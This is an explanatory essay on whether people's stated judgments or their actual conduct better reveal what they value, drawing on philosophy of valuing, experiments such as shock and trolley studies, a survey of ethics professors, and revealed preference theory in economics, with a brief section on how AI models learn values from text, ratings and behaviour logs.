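# Judgments versus conduct as evidence of what humans value

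## What is the disagreement about, and what is it to value something?

People's values are what they care about and think worth living by, such as honesty, health or the welfare of animals. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how to find out what a person values. Some rely mainly on the person's judgments about what is right or good, while others rely mainly on conduct, meaning what the person does when the choice has real consequences. The two methods often give the same answer, since most people who think they should feed their children also feed them. The dispute concerns the judgment-conduct gap, the difference between what a person judges right and what that person does.

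A woman says that smoking is a bad choice for her. She has thought about it, nobody is pressing her to say it, and she means it, but she then steps outside and lights a cigarette.

She may value her health more than smoking and smoke out of weakness of will. Or she may value smoking more than the health she loses by it and not admit this, perhaps even to herself. Something other than her values may also explain why she smokes, such as nicotine dependence or a job that allows only smoking breaks. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the right explanation may differ from one cigarette to the next.

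Research on addiction gives the last reading some support, though less than people often assume. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, argue that once addiction is under way the desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own". But they seek a middle path, and point out that someone who can't control the brain system behind a desire may still have some control over how it affects her actions. Pickard, in *Craving for drugs*, argues that craving is not irresistible. If so, nicotine can explain why the smoker felt a strong pull without fully explaining why she gave in to it. Her sincerity doesn't settle whether she was weak or compelled. Flanagan, in *What is it like to be an addict?*, a philosopher's account of his own addiction, describes telling himself, his family and his doctors that he wanted not to use, meaning it, and using "again and again". His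 testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was hiding a preference from others, but it fits weakness and compulsion about equally well.

The smoker's judgment is about her own good, so it is prudential rather than moral. It would become a moral judgment if she smoked beside a sleeping baby. Either way it is her better judgment, meaning her judgment about which available option is best overall, and it may be mistaken. Philosophers call free, intentional action against one's better judgment akrasia, or weakness of will, and some doubt that it ever happens.

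### Three questions that people run together

"What does she really value?" can be a question about what values are. It can also be about which facts about her are evidence that she holds one value rather than another, or about which of her values she, or anyone who wants to help her, should act on. Doctors easily separate the corresponding questions of what diabetes is, which test detects it and whether to treat a particular patient, even though the answers bear on each other.

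It is easy to confuse what values are with what counts as evidence of them. Someone who thinks values are a kind of judgment might still trust conduct more as evidence, because people flatter themselves when asked. Someone who thinks values are patterns of conduct might still begin by asking, because asking is easy and people know a good deal about their own habits. Neither of them has yet said whether a friend should hand the smoker a lighter. A person can also value something that isn't worth having. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, remarks in reply to a reader that a person can value a genocidal cause and make sacrifices for it.

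### Accounts of valuing

The simplest account says that to value a thing is to be disposed to choose it. Revealed preference theory in economics is similar, in that it infers what people prefer from what they pick. On this account the smoker values smoking, at least when she lights up, and what she says about it is just more of her behavior. The account has the merit that people can't count as valuing something merely by saying they do. Its weakness is that it leaves little room for her predicament, since a value she regularly chooses against hardly counts as hers. A defender can weaken this objection a little by replying that a disposition shows itself over many occasions, and that a smoker who also buys nicotine patches and throws away half-full packets has a more mixed disposition than one cigarette suggests.

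A richer account looks at what people want to want. Harry Frankfurt supplied the concepts for it in his essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's collection *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He imagines two drug addicts with the same physiological condition, both of whom always give in. One hates the craving, fights it and wants to be moved by the desire to abstain. The other has no preference about which desire moves him, and Frankfurt calls him a "wanton". The two may behave identically, but only the first acts against a second-order volition.

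Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains that others turned his idea into an account of valuing. The philosopher David Lewis did so most directly, writing that "valuing is just desiring to desire" (quoted in Jahn and Beck, *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, 2023). By this definition, if the smoker wishes she had no taste for cigarettes and a stronger desire for clean lungs, she values clean lungs, whether or not she smokes. If she is content with her craving, she values smoking. Lewis kept this separate from the question of what is in fact valuable. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) he proposed, roughly, that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions for valuing. People in less than ideal conditions can therefore value things that are not values.

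The bare formula seems too broad. Frankfurt describes a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a desire for their drug, so as to understand them better, but has no wish to take it. It would be odd to say that he values the drug. Requiring a second-order volition excludes this case, but it doesn't answer the objection that Watson (1975) raised against Frankfurt in *Free Agency*. Watson argued that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. This leaves unexplained why the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving should represent her any more than the craving does. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself decisively to one desire, so that no further question arises. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment is what matters, not the ranking of desires. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order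 Desires Are Not What Matters*, raises a different objection. Many people feel that a reluctant heroin addict's craving is no part of her true self, and Knobe disputes that second-order desires are what matters in such cases.

Watson proposes that to value something is to judge it good. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. Watson calls these values her valuational system. Combined with her beliefs about the facts, they yield verdicts about what to do. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. The two systems overlap heavily but need not match. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good about doing so. More often, a person sees some good in what she wants but wants it more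 strongly than that good warrants.

The smoker is probably in this more common position. On Watson's account, she values her health, and her craving motivates her independently of her judgment. But she may also sincerely think that the after-dinner cigarette is a pleasure worth something, though worth less than her health. Watson observes that some activities have value for us only because we have an appetite for them, and he uses tobacco as an example. Finishing a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed makes no sense to someone who has never felt the craving.

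Watson's account complicates the evidence in two ways. First, a desire can distort judgment for as long as it lasts. With the packet open, the smoker may say and believe that one more is worth it, though he denied this an hour earlier and would deny it again an hour later. Watson therefore asks about a cool moment, and he concedes that the phenomenon makes a person's values hard to identify. Second, Watson says that if an alleged value never inclined someone to act, even in appropriate circumstances, this would disconfirm the claim that she held it. Much depends on which circumstances count as appropriate. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston's symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that illness, exhaustion or despair can leave people able to see all the good to be won but without the will to pursue it. Inaction from someone in that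 state is weak evidence about her values.

The remaining account treats valuing as a pattern of belief, feeling and action. Samuel Scheffler's version, which Jahn and Beck set out, has four elements: a belief that the thing is good or worthy, a susceptibility to emotions about it, a disposition to regard those emotions as merited, and a disposition to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. The smoker could meet all four with respect to her health. She believes it matters, worries about her cough, thinks the worry justified, and counts damage to her lungs as a reason not to smoke. Scheffler's list requires her to give that reason weight in deliberation, and she can do so and still decide to smoke.

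Schwitzgebel is less lenient. His motto, from *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), is "To have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way." Valuing your marriage partly means saying that you do, but it also means putting time into working through tensions, being willing to compromise your career and feeling alarm when your spouse grows distant. People match such profiles more or less closely, and when the match is poor enough, Schwitzgebel thinks the correct answer to "does she value it?" is "kind of". He discusses a dieter who eats the cake while telling himself he shouldn't, and the smoker is similar. Her short-term dispositions favor the cigarette, but once she has put it out they mostly vanish, her long-term dispositions take over again, and she regrets smoking it.

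Schwitzgebel also objects on moral grounds to crediting people with whatever values they sincerely endorse. He thinks it encourages comfortable self-images, so that a man who treats women as stupid can still consider himself an egalitarian. This objection has some merit, and it applies more strongly to the man than to the smoker, whose lapses mostly harm herself. A critic will reply that "kind of" describes the smoker accurately but doesn't explain why her behavior differs from what she says.

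Jahn and Beck trace much of this disagreement to a choice between two accounts of valuing, which the parties rarely make explicit. On a surface-account, valuing consists only of dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On a layer-account, valuing is a mental state that represents something as valuable and usually causes those dispositions. Their test case is Barak, a devoted partner who falls into a severe depression. He stops making an effort, hardly reacts to his partner's joys and troubles, and gives her needs no special weight, yet he says sincerely that he values the relationship. A surface-account implies that he no longer values it, while a layer-account allows that he still does, with his assertion as the evidence.

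They don't say which account is right, and they think the choice depends largely on what one wants the concept for. Those who want to explain behavior by its causes in the mind will lean toward the account with layers. Those who want to know how people will act when it matters, or to push people to examine themselves honestly, will lean toward the surface-account. Awkwardly, they point out, someone might adopt the surface-account because she values honest self-examination, then apply it to herself and find that she doesn't value it.

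If valuing is a pattern in observable behavior, smoking a cigarette is a small part of what the smoker's values consist in. If valuing is an underlying state, smoking the cigarette is evidence about her values, and better evidence can outweigh it. On all but the simplest account, one cigarette settles very little about what she values. One sincere statement also settles little, unless she made it in the right conditions.

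### Considered moral judgment

John Rawls tried to spell out such conditions for moral judgments in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted judgments reliable enough to test ethical principles against, somewhat as observations test a scientific theory. The person judging must not stand to gain or suffer personally from the verdict. The case must be a real conflict of interests, and the judge must first have inquired carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain of the verdict, and it must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places reach the same one on similar cases. It also must not come from consciously applying a moral theory, because it could not then serve as an independent test of that theory. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also set aside judgments made when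 people are upset or frightened.

A considered moral judgment is one that someone reaches calmly, with the relevant facts in mind and no strong personal stake. The smoker's judgment about her own smoking does not qualify, however long she has thought about it, because her health and pleasure are at stake. Her judgment about whether a stranger may smoke in a shared hospital room might qualify.

Most of what researchers collect falls well short of this standard. A survey answer may take five seconds and may reflect what the respondent thinks a decent person would say. It also often concerns a hypothetical case, which Rawls's 1951 conditions exclude. Quick approval, such as a nod or a "like", takes even less thought, because the person is reacting to something already in front of her and may not have compared it with anything. Survey answers and considered judgments both count as professed values,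 the values a person states or endorses when asked. Her practiced values are those that would best explain what she does. Evidence that professed values differ from practiced values is therefore not yet evidence that considered judgments differ from conduct.

### Why the question arises for AI

AI models learn about human values from different kinds of records that people leave. Language models start from written text, where people state and defend their values and also describe, in novels, court reports and confessions, how people behave. A model trained only to predict such text is called a base model. Developers then train it further on example answers and on ratings, in which people or other AI models mark which answers are better. This produces a post-trained model, the kind that most chatbot users talk to. A rating can be careful, but a hurried one is close to quick approval. Other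 systems, such as video or product recommenders, learn from logs of behavior, including clicks, purchases and minutes watched. The smoker could turn up in all three kinds of data. On a forum she writes that she ought to quit, as a rater she may prefer the answer that tells her not to be so hard on herself, and her purchase history includes a packet of cigarettes every other day.

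## How often do judgments and conduct come apart?

One smoker's example can't show how common or how wide the gap between judgment and conduct is. Psychologists have tried to measure it by giving the same moral choice to some people as a hypothetical and to others as a real decision. They have also asked people what is right and then checked what those same people do.

### Money against another person's pain

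In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 volunteers in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 trials, a stranger was due to receive a painful electric shock, and the volunteer could pay up to £1 to weaken it. Paying the full £1 cancelled the shock. Volunteers had already met the stranger, who was secretly working with the researchers, and had felt a mild shock themselves. After each decision they watched a video of the stranger's hand reacting, which they believed was live. Any money they had left could be randomly multiplied by up to ten. Another 26 people only read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

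The readers said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep anything at the stranger's expense, but all 20 people with real money did. People don't seem to expect this, since 74% of 88 others who heard about the experiment predicted that participants would protect the stranger more when the shocks were real.

Most of the real deciders seem to have believed the shocks were real. The researchers dropped four who had serious doubts, and the remaining 20 averaged 1.85 on an eight-point scale on which 1 meant complete belief. The 15 firmest believers kept an average of £11.75, nearly as much as the whole group. FeldmanHall and colleagues point out that anyone who had behaved selfishly had a motive to say afterwards that the shocks seemed fake, so the low scores are fairly reassuring.

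The meaning of the £11 difference is less clear. The readers had a nearly yes-or-no choice between spending the £20 to prevent the shocks and keeping it, whereas the real deciders could compromise on every trial. The researchers ran three more imaginary versions, each more concrete than the last, and people kept more money at each step. In the most concrete one, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 trials, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. The group was small, and some of them may have cared little about imaginary pain. But the result suggests that many readers of the short version had not pictured the decision in enough detail, and were not hiding selfish plans.

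The experiment also doesn't measure moral judgment in the strict sense, because the readers predicted what they would do and didn't have to say what a person ought to do. Someone can wrongly predict how generous he will be without changing his view of generosity.

### Mice, then people

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked students at Ghent University to rate how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice the few for the many in ten stories. The stories resembled the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A week or two later, 192 of the students came to the laboratory one at a time and found two cages of mice wired to a shock machine. In 20 seconds, a very painful but nonlethal shock would go to the cage with five mice unless the student pressed a button to send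 it to the cage with one. No mouse actually received a shock. A separate group of 83 students rated the same ten stories, then read about the mice and said whether they would press the button.

When the mice were real, 16% of the students left the five to be shocked, while 34% said they would when the mice were imaginary. Students who approved of sacrificing the few in the stories were more likely to say they would press the button, but their ratings did not reliably predict whether they pressed it in the laboratory. Those who approved more strongly did have fewer doubts about their decision and less discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

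People in the Cambridge study were more selfish when the choice was real than when it was imagined. In the Ghent study, a real choice made people more willing to harm one animal to spare five. Many moral philosophers would call that an improvement, and others would call it a lapse. So a difference between imagined and real choices doesn't always mean that people fall short of their standards.

Whether the students believed the setup is a bigger worry with the mice. On average they said they had been 55% sure that no shocks would come, though hindsight may have raised this figure, since they gave it in a debriefing where they also learned that the mice were safe. Only 12 had been certain, most had felt very uncomfortable, and the results were much the same without the skeptics. Still, a student who thinks the shock may well be fake faces a slightly different choice from one reading a story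 in which the shock is certain.

Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that the ratings' statistically significant link to imaginary choices, and the lack of one to real choices, doesn't establish that they predict imaginary choices better. When they tested that difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this but replied that their study was too small for such a test to settle the matter either way. The mouse experiment is therefore decent evidence that average choices shift when they become real, but weaker evidence that moral ratings are unrelated to conduct.

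Larger studies have since found a link between judgments and conduct. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn's group had 794 participants choose whether two people or a third person would receive a painful shock, and this time the shocks were real. According to the abstract, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" what participants did, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), Dickinson replaced the people in trolley problems with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier, and those answers still predicted some of their choices. The stakes were tiny, but because the link lasted at least four years, it is unlikely to reflect only a passing mood.

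Participants in Bostyn's study of human shocks faced the same choice twice, and about a third of them switched. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision didn't help predict the second. If a decision made a short while ago doesn't predict the next one, it is unreasonable to expect a judgment stated two weeks earlier to predict it well.

Most of those who switched did so for a moral reason, to share the pain fairly. Others thought that two people suffering together were better off than one suffering alone, or wanted to leave it to fate. The standard dilemmas don't measure any of these concerns. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue more generally that researchers can't infer a person's moral reasoning from a choice to act or not to act. In the mouse experiment, for example, a student who hesitated for 20 seconds counts the same as one who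 refused on principle.

### Ethics professors

Shocks in a laboratory are a long way from ordinary life. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, looked at everyday conduct among people who think about morality for a living. They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, at universities in five US states. The survey first asked how good or bad various acts were, on a nine-point scale, and then asked what the respondents did themselves. For some acts the researchers could check. They had voting records, and they sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. These are some of the results, from the 2011 manuscript of the study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*:

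| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals' meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rated giving 10% of income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income that donors said they gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Rated not consistently answering student emails as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
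| Average number of replies to the three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The ethicists held stricter views on meat and charity than professors outside philosophy, but they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. The gap between views and conduct was largest for meat. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating it bad, but the two groups differed little in whether they ate it at dinner. However, 27% of ethicists reported eating no mammals at all, compared with 13% of professors outside philosophy.

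Comparing individuals shows a closer, though imperfect, match between judgment and conduct on eating meat. Across all three groups, 27% of those who rated eating meat as bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of everyone else.

Professors' views on neglecting student emails had little relation to how often they replied. Those who thought it was bad answered 63% of the test messages, and the rest answered 61%. Some professors later said they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they knew, which may partly explain the result.

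The correlation between how good people thought voting was and how often records showed them voting was .36 for ethicists, .14 for other philosophers and .01 for other professors. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. These figures are the study's strongest evidence for the idea that moral reflection brings conduct into line with judgment, but the charity results are evidence against it, since ethicists had the weakest link of the three groups there. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined the results for all the issues in a meta-analysis, the correlation between attitude and behavior was between .15 and .24, depending on the group and the method, and the groups did not differ reliably.

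### Why the wording of the question matters

People's views on how good it is to give away 10% of one's income did not correlate with how much they said they gave to charity. But the survey also asked what percentage of income a typical professor should give, and those answers correlated with reported giving at .33 for ethicists, .46 for other philosophers and .62 for other professors.

The two questions measure different things. Someone can think that giving a tenth is splendid but not required, so her high rating is weak evidence of how much she expects of herself. It also doesn't show which charities she thinks deserve money, or whether she thinks she should start giving this year. The percentage question asks how much people like her should give, in the same unit used to measure what they do give. A general attitude is only one of many influences on a particular act, so it predicts that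 act poorly, although it may better predict a total over many occasions. A researcher who compares a broad value such as "generosity" with one donation will find a weak link even among people who live up to their views.

Some of the strong link may be spurious, though. Each professor reported both percentages in the same sitting, and one who donates 3% may decide that 3% is about right for professors because it is what he donates.

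### Answers that make people look good

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Schwitzgebel and Rust could detect some of it. Of the philosophers who didn't appear on the membership list of the American Philosophical Association, about four in ten said they were members. Among 122 professors who said they answered every student email and who had received all three test messages, only 31% had answered all three. But the professors slightly underreported how often they had voted in elections since 2000. The philosophers with the most suspicious answers condemned dishonesty in surveys more strongly than the others did.

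The bias can make the gap between judgment and conduct look wider than it is. Suppose a man privately thinks eating meat is a minor matter, but says it is very bad because he thinks a decent person would say so. If he eats meat, his conduct conflicts much more with what he says than with what he believes. Bostyn and colleagues mention a similar possibility for their hypothetical dilemmas, where people may answer partly to signal their virtue.

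Relying on people's own accounts of their conduct can also hide a gap between judgment and conduct. Professors who judged ignoring emails more harshly also claimed to answer more of their emails, with a correlation of .26, but their judgments had no detectable link to whether they actually replied to test emails. A survey alone would have suggested that these professors' conduct modestly matched their judgments.

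### What a correlation can show

With a correlation of .2 between judgment and conduct, a straight-line relationship with judgment accounts for 4% of the variation in conduct (.2 squared). If half of a group condemns an act and half of the group avoids it, the same correlation means that 60% of those who condemn the act avoid it, compared with 40% of the rest. The answers about meat, 27% against 47%, show a correlation of about the same size. That would make a large difference over a lifetime of dinners, but it is of little use for predicting what one professor ate on a particular night.

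A correlation also doesn't measure how far people fall short of their own standards. If every professor gave exactly half of what she thought she should, the correlation would be perfect even though all of them fell short. If nearly everyone judges alike, as with student emails, the correlation will probably be low however well people behave, because their judgments vary so little.

A weak correlation between judgments and conduct also doesn't show which of the two is misleading. Suppose a professor says it is bad to neglect students but ignores two out of three emails from them. She may have said it only to be polite. Or she may have meant it, but the emails arrived in a week when she was ill, three messages were too few to reveal her habits, or she didn't have time to answer. She may also have meant it and been lazy. All of these would weaken the correlation in the same way. A strong correlation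 is ambiguous too, because people may shape their judgments to excuse what they already do, which Schwitzgebel and Rust call the rationalization view. A man who eats meat daily and finds nothing wrong with it is consistent, but he may have settled on the diet before he formed the judgment.

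## Do choices reveal what a person prefers?

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to look only at what people choose, not at what they say. Many economists have worked this way since 1938, when Paul Samuelson published a short paper on consumer behavior. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, a number representing how highly a person ranks a set of goods, but nobody could observe it. Samuelson looked for rules that consistent purchases would follow, so that an economist would need only prices, incomes and records of what people bought. His paper led to revealed preference theory.

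The basic rule of revealed preference theory is the weak axiom. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Under the axiom, she must not then buy the other basket when she could have afforded the first. In symbols, suppose she buys basket x at prices p and a different basket y at prices q. If p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p, then q·x must be greater than q·y.

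Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper buys three apples and four pears for £11. She could have bought four apples and three pears for £10, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more pears. On Tuesday apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys four apples and three pears for £11, although three apples and four pears would have cost £10. This choice reveals the opposite preference, so the two choices together violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

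No fixed ranking on which more fruit is always better can explain both purchases. On Monday she could have bought four apples and three pears and spent the spare pound on a fifth apple. She didn't, so she must rank her own basket at least as high as the one with five apples and three pears, and therefore higher than the one with only four apples and three pears. The same reasoning about Tuesday gives the reverse ranking. She may still have had her reasons. Perhaps her tastes changed overnight, or perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of good fruit, since she bought more of the more expensive fruit both times.

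The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can obey it and still reveal a cycle of preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to rule out cycles of any length. He showed that a shopper who obeys the stronger version buys exactly what she would if she were maximizing some utility function. So revealed preference theory, which began as an attempt to do without utility, ended up with the same implications for demand as utility theory.

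Sydney Afriat made the theory usable with real records, which are always finite. He proved in 1967 that a list of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when one can find a utility number u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for the worth of an extra pound on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

u_i − u_j ≤ λ_j × p_j·(x_i − x_j).

On both of our shopper's days, the basket she left behind cost £1 less than the one she bought. The inequalities therefore require Tuesday's utility to be lower than Monday's by at least Monday's λ, and Monday's utility to be lower than Tuesday's by at least Tuesday's λ. No numbers can satisfy both requirements. When a list passes, economists can use it to build a utility function and predict purchases they haven't observed.

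A person can pass the test without revealing what she prefers. If the shopper had spent £10 each day and bought more of whichever fruit was cheaper, she would have passed, but she would have revealed nothing about which of the two baskets she prefers, because each day the other one cost £11. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which someone always picks whatever will make him least happy because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent and a utility function fits them, but it ranks everything in the opposite order to his desires. Someone who gives nothing to charity year after year also satisfies the axioms, whether he is indifferent or regrets it.

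### A method, a rule about evidence and a definition

People use "revealed preference" for the method just described, for the claim that economists should accept only choices as evidence, and for the claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. The method is useful even if both claims are false. The last claim is the most disputed. Dietrich and List (2012) call it behaviorism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and defend the rival view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are as real as the electrons physicists infer from observations. If mentalism is right, hesitation, regret and what people say can all be evidence of a preference.

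Behaviorists in economics usually claim less than their critics suppose. The philosopher Christopher Clarke points out that they use "preference" as a technical term for patterns of choice. An economist can use the word this way at work and still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning that she likes it more. But preferences in this technical sense can't settle what people value. An economist who defines preference as choice can say that a smoker "prefers" to smoke, but he is only applying his definition and hasn't discovered that she doesn't care about her health.

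### Choices also depend on beliefs

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. An economist who inferred that Sam prefers wasabi would wrongly expect Sam to eat more of it. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, concludes from the role of belief that preferences are subjective states, which determine people's choices only in combination with their beliefs. Inferring Sam's beliefs from behavior as well doesn't help, because eating the wasabi is evidence that Sam mistook it for avocado only if we already know that Sam dislikes wasabi.

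Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this. She argues that economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that Sam chose a spoonful of avocado, but that they can still define preference in terms of choice. On her proposal, a feature belongs in the description if believing it present or absent would change what the person chooses. Critics reply that this test reintroduces motives, since the description includes the heat of the paste and not the color of the spoon because Sam cares only about the heat.

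Thoma can answer that an economist may find out which features matter by watching choices change, without any theory of why they matter. That seems right when someone can vary the features one at a time, but it is harder to tell which features mattered from a single moral choice. If a shopper buys eggs from caged hens because she misread the box, her purchase isn't evidence of how much she cares about hens, and nobody can tell from a record of the sale whether she misread it.

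### Can a pattern of choice explain a choice?

People often explain a choice by a preference, as when they say that a woman ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. If her preference is just her pattern of ordering, this seems to mean only that she ordered vegetarian food because she orders vegetarian food. The economist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, accepts this. He holds that we say someone prefers an option because she chooses it, and that it is a fallacy to say she chooses it because she prefers it.

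Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, resists the objection by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. Her later paper, *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), argues that patterns of choice can also be causes. Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two groups live on a grid. Each resident stays if a large enough share of the neighbors are from the same group, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty space that meets this threshold. When the groups are about equal in size, a random pattern emerges if everyone's threshold is below one third, and the groups separate if it is above. The model doesn't explain why residents have these thresholds, but changing the thresholds changes where everyone ends up. If a cause is something that would make a difference to the outcome, the dispositions to move are causes.

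This is a good explanation of a segregated city, but it doesn't help much in working out what the residents value. One resident may move out of contempt for the other group and another to be near people who speak her language, and the model doesn't distinguish between these motives.

*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) makes a different case for behaviorism. A woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her choices consistent, an economist has to rank very detailed options, such as coffee on a morning with no meeting. She probably just likes coffee and wants to keep her nerves down, and has no attitude as detailed as that. Thoma therefore thinks it better to treat the detailed ranking as a summary of her choices. This also lets economists apply the same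 theory to choices made from habit, impulse or duty, and even to the choices of rats and pigeons.

Critics object that a bare summary of choices can fit every observation and still mislead. If an economist had watched the woman only on mornings without meetings, "always prefers coffee" would have summarized her choices perfectly and been wrong only as a claim about what produced them. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) partly answers this objection by proposing two steps, first fitting preferences to the choices and then asking which mental states best explain the pattern. That is sensible, but her values come in only at the second step, where the economist can ask her about the meeting.

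An example from the philosopher Guala shows what asking people about their choices can add to observing them. Tony and Vince both give nothing toward a neighborhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair, while Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. A behaviorist of Clarke's kind can count Tony's expectation among the circumstances of his choice and say that he would give if he expected others to. But until the neighbors start giving, Tony's regret is the best evidence that this is true of him and not of Vince. Guala's own view, which falls between the two camps, is that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different people.

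### The last apple

Amartya Sen's best-known counterexample concerns manners. A dinner guest who sees one apple left on the table takes nothing, so as not to seem greedy, but would have taken one if there had been two. He chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that the choices look inconsistent only if one ignores the guest's motives and the options in front of him.

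A defender can describe the options in more detail. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so the guest never reversed himself. This is a fair reply, but without some limit it would make anyone's choices consistent. Our fruit shopper could say that buying pears when they are expensive is a different act from buying them when they are cheap. To decide which redescriptions to allow, we need to know what the chooser cares about, which is what we were trying to learn from the choices.

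The guest's politeness is a small example of what Sen, in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977), calls commitment, which he contrasts with sympathy. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare improves if you succeed. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Economists can fit sympathy into a theory of self-interest by letting one person's welfare depend on another's. They can try to fit commitment in too, by counting the satisfaction of having done one's duty. Osmani reports Sen's answer that people often keep commitments simply because they feel they ought to, even though the satisfaction doesn't make up for what they sacrifice.

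If Sen is right, a choice can be good evidence of a person's moral values but poor evidence of what would make her better off. A sacrifice that brings her nothing in return would be especially informative about her values. But to an observer, a donation made from commitment looks the same as one made to relieve the donor's own distress or to impress a colleague. Sen also thinks that people can rank their own preference rankings, much as Frankfurt's reluctant addict has desires about his desires. Someone may wish she ranked generosity higher, but her donations will reflect the ranking she has.

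### Preference as an overall verdict

For Hausman, a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. A person ranks one option against another (comparative), as she sees them (subjective), given everything she considers relevant (total), including her moral commitments. Her ranking may be careless or short-lived. If a woman keeps a ruinous promise, Sen would say she acts from commitment against her own interest, while Hausman would say that, all things considered, she preferred to keep it.

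On Hausman's view, a moral value is one of many influences on a preference. The professor who ignored two of the three test emails may value answering students and still have ranked finishing a grant application higher that afternoon. Her choice shows at most which consideration outweighed the other. To learn how much weight she gives to students, one would have to watch her over many afternoons, when her competing tasks mattered more or less. The view fits the smoker less well. She says that quitting would be better overall and then lights up, so either her ranking changed for a few minutes or she acted against it. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner rejects Hausman's definition and argues that economics doesn't need an explicit one.

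Hausman's account allows for preferences about things that nobody gets to choose. Rubinstein and Salant mention liking one season better than another. Many moral concerns are like this. A person can care a great deal about how a distant war ends without ever facing a choice that affects it. Her vote may express some of these concerns, even if her purchases don't.

### When a choice is a mistake

Economists also use choices to judge what is good for people, and mistaken choices can mislead them. Rubinstein and Salant describe a decision maker who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order. He ignores the contents and picks A because that file is on top. An observer would be wrong to conclude that he thought A was the better candidate.

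B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to handle such cases in 2009. They count one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. If the employer picks whichever file is on top, this test ranks neither candidate above the other. To rank more options, an economist may discard choices that people made under misleading conditions, if there is evidence that they misunderstood their options. In one of the two economists' examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left, sees a clear road and steps in front of a car, but his choice isn't taken as evidence that he wanted to be hit.

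The proposal still relies on choices, but something other than choice has to identify the conditions that make them misleading. That is easy with traffic and much harder with the smoker, whose craving may or may not distort her view of the cigarette. Robert Sugden and two colleagues raise a related objection in *‘On the Econ within’*, arguing that economists who correct people's choices for error implicitly assume a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would emerge if the errors were removed. There may be no such agent, and an economist who looks for one may mistake his own opinions for its preferences.

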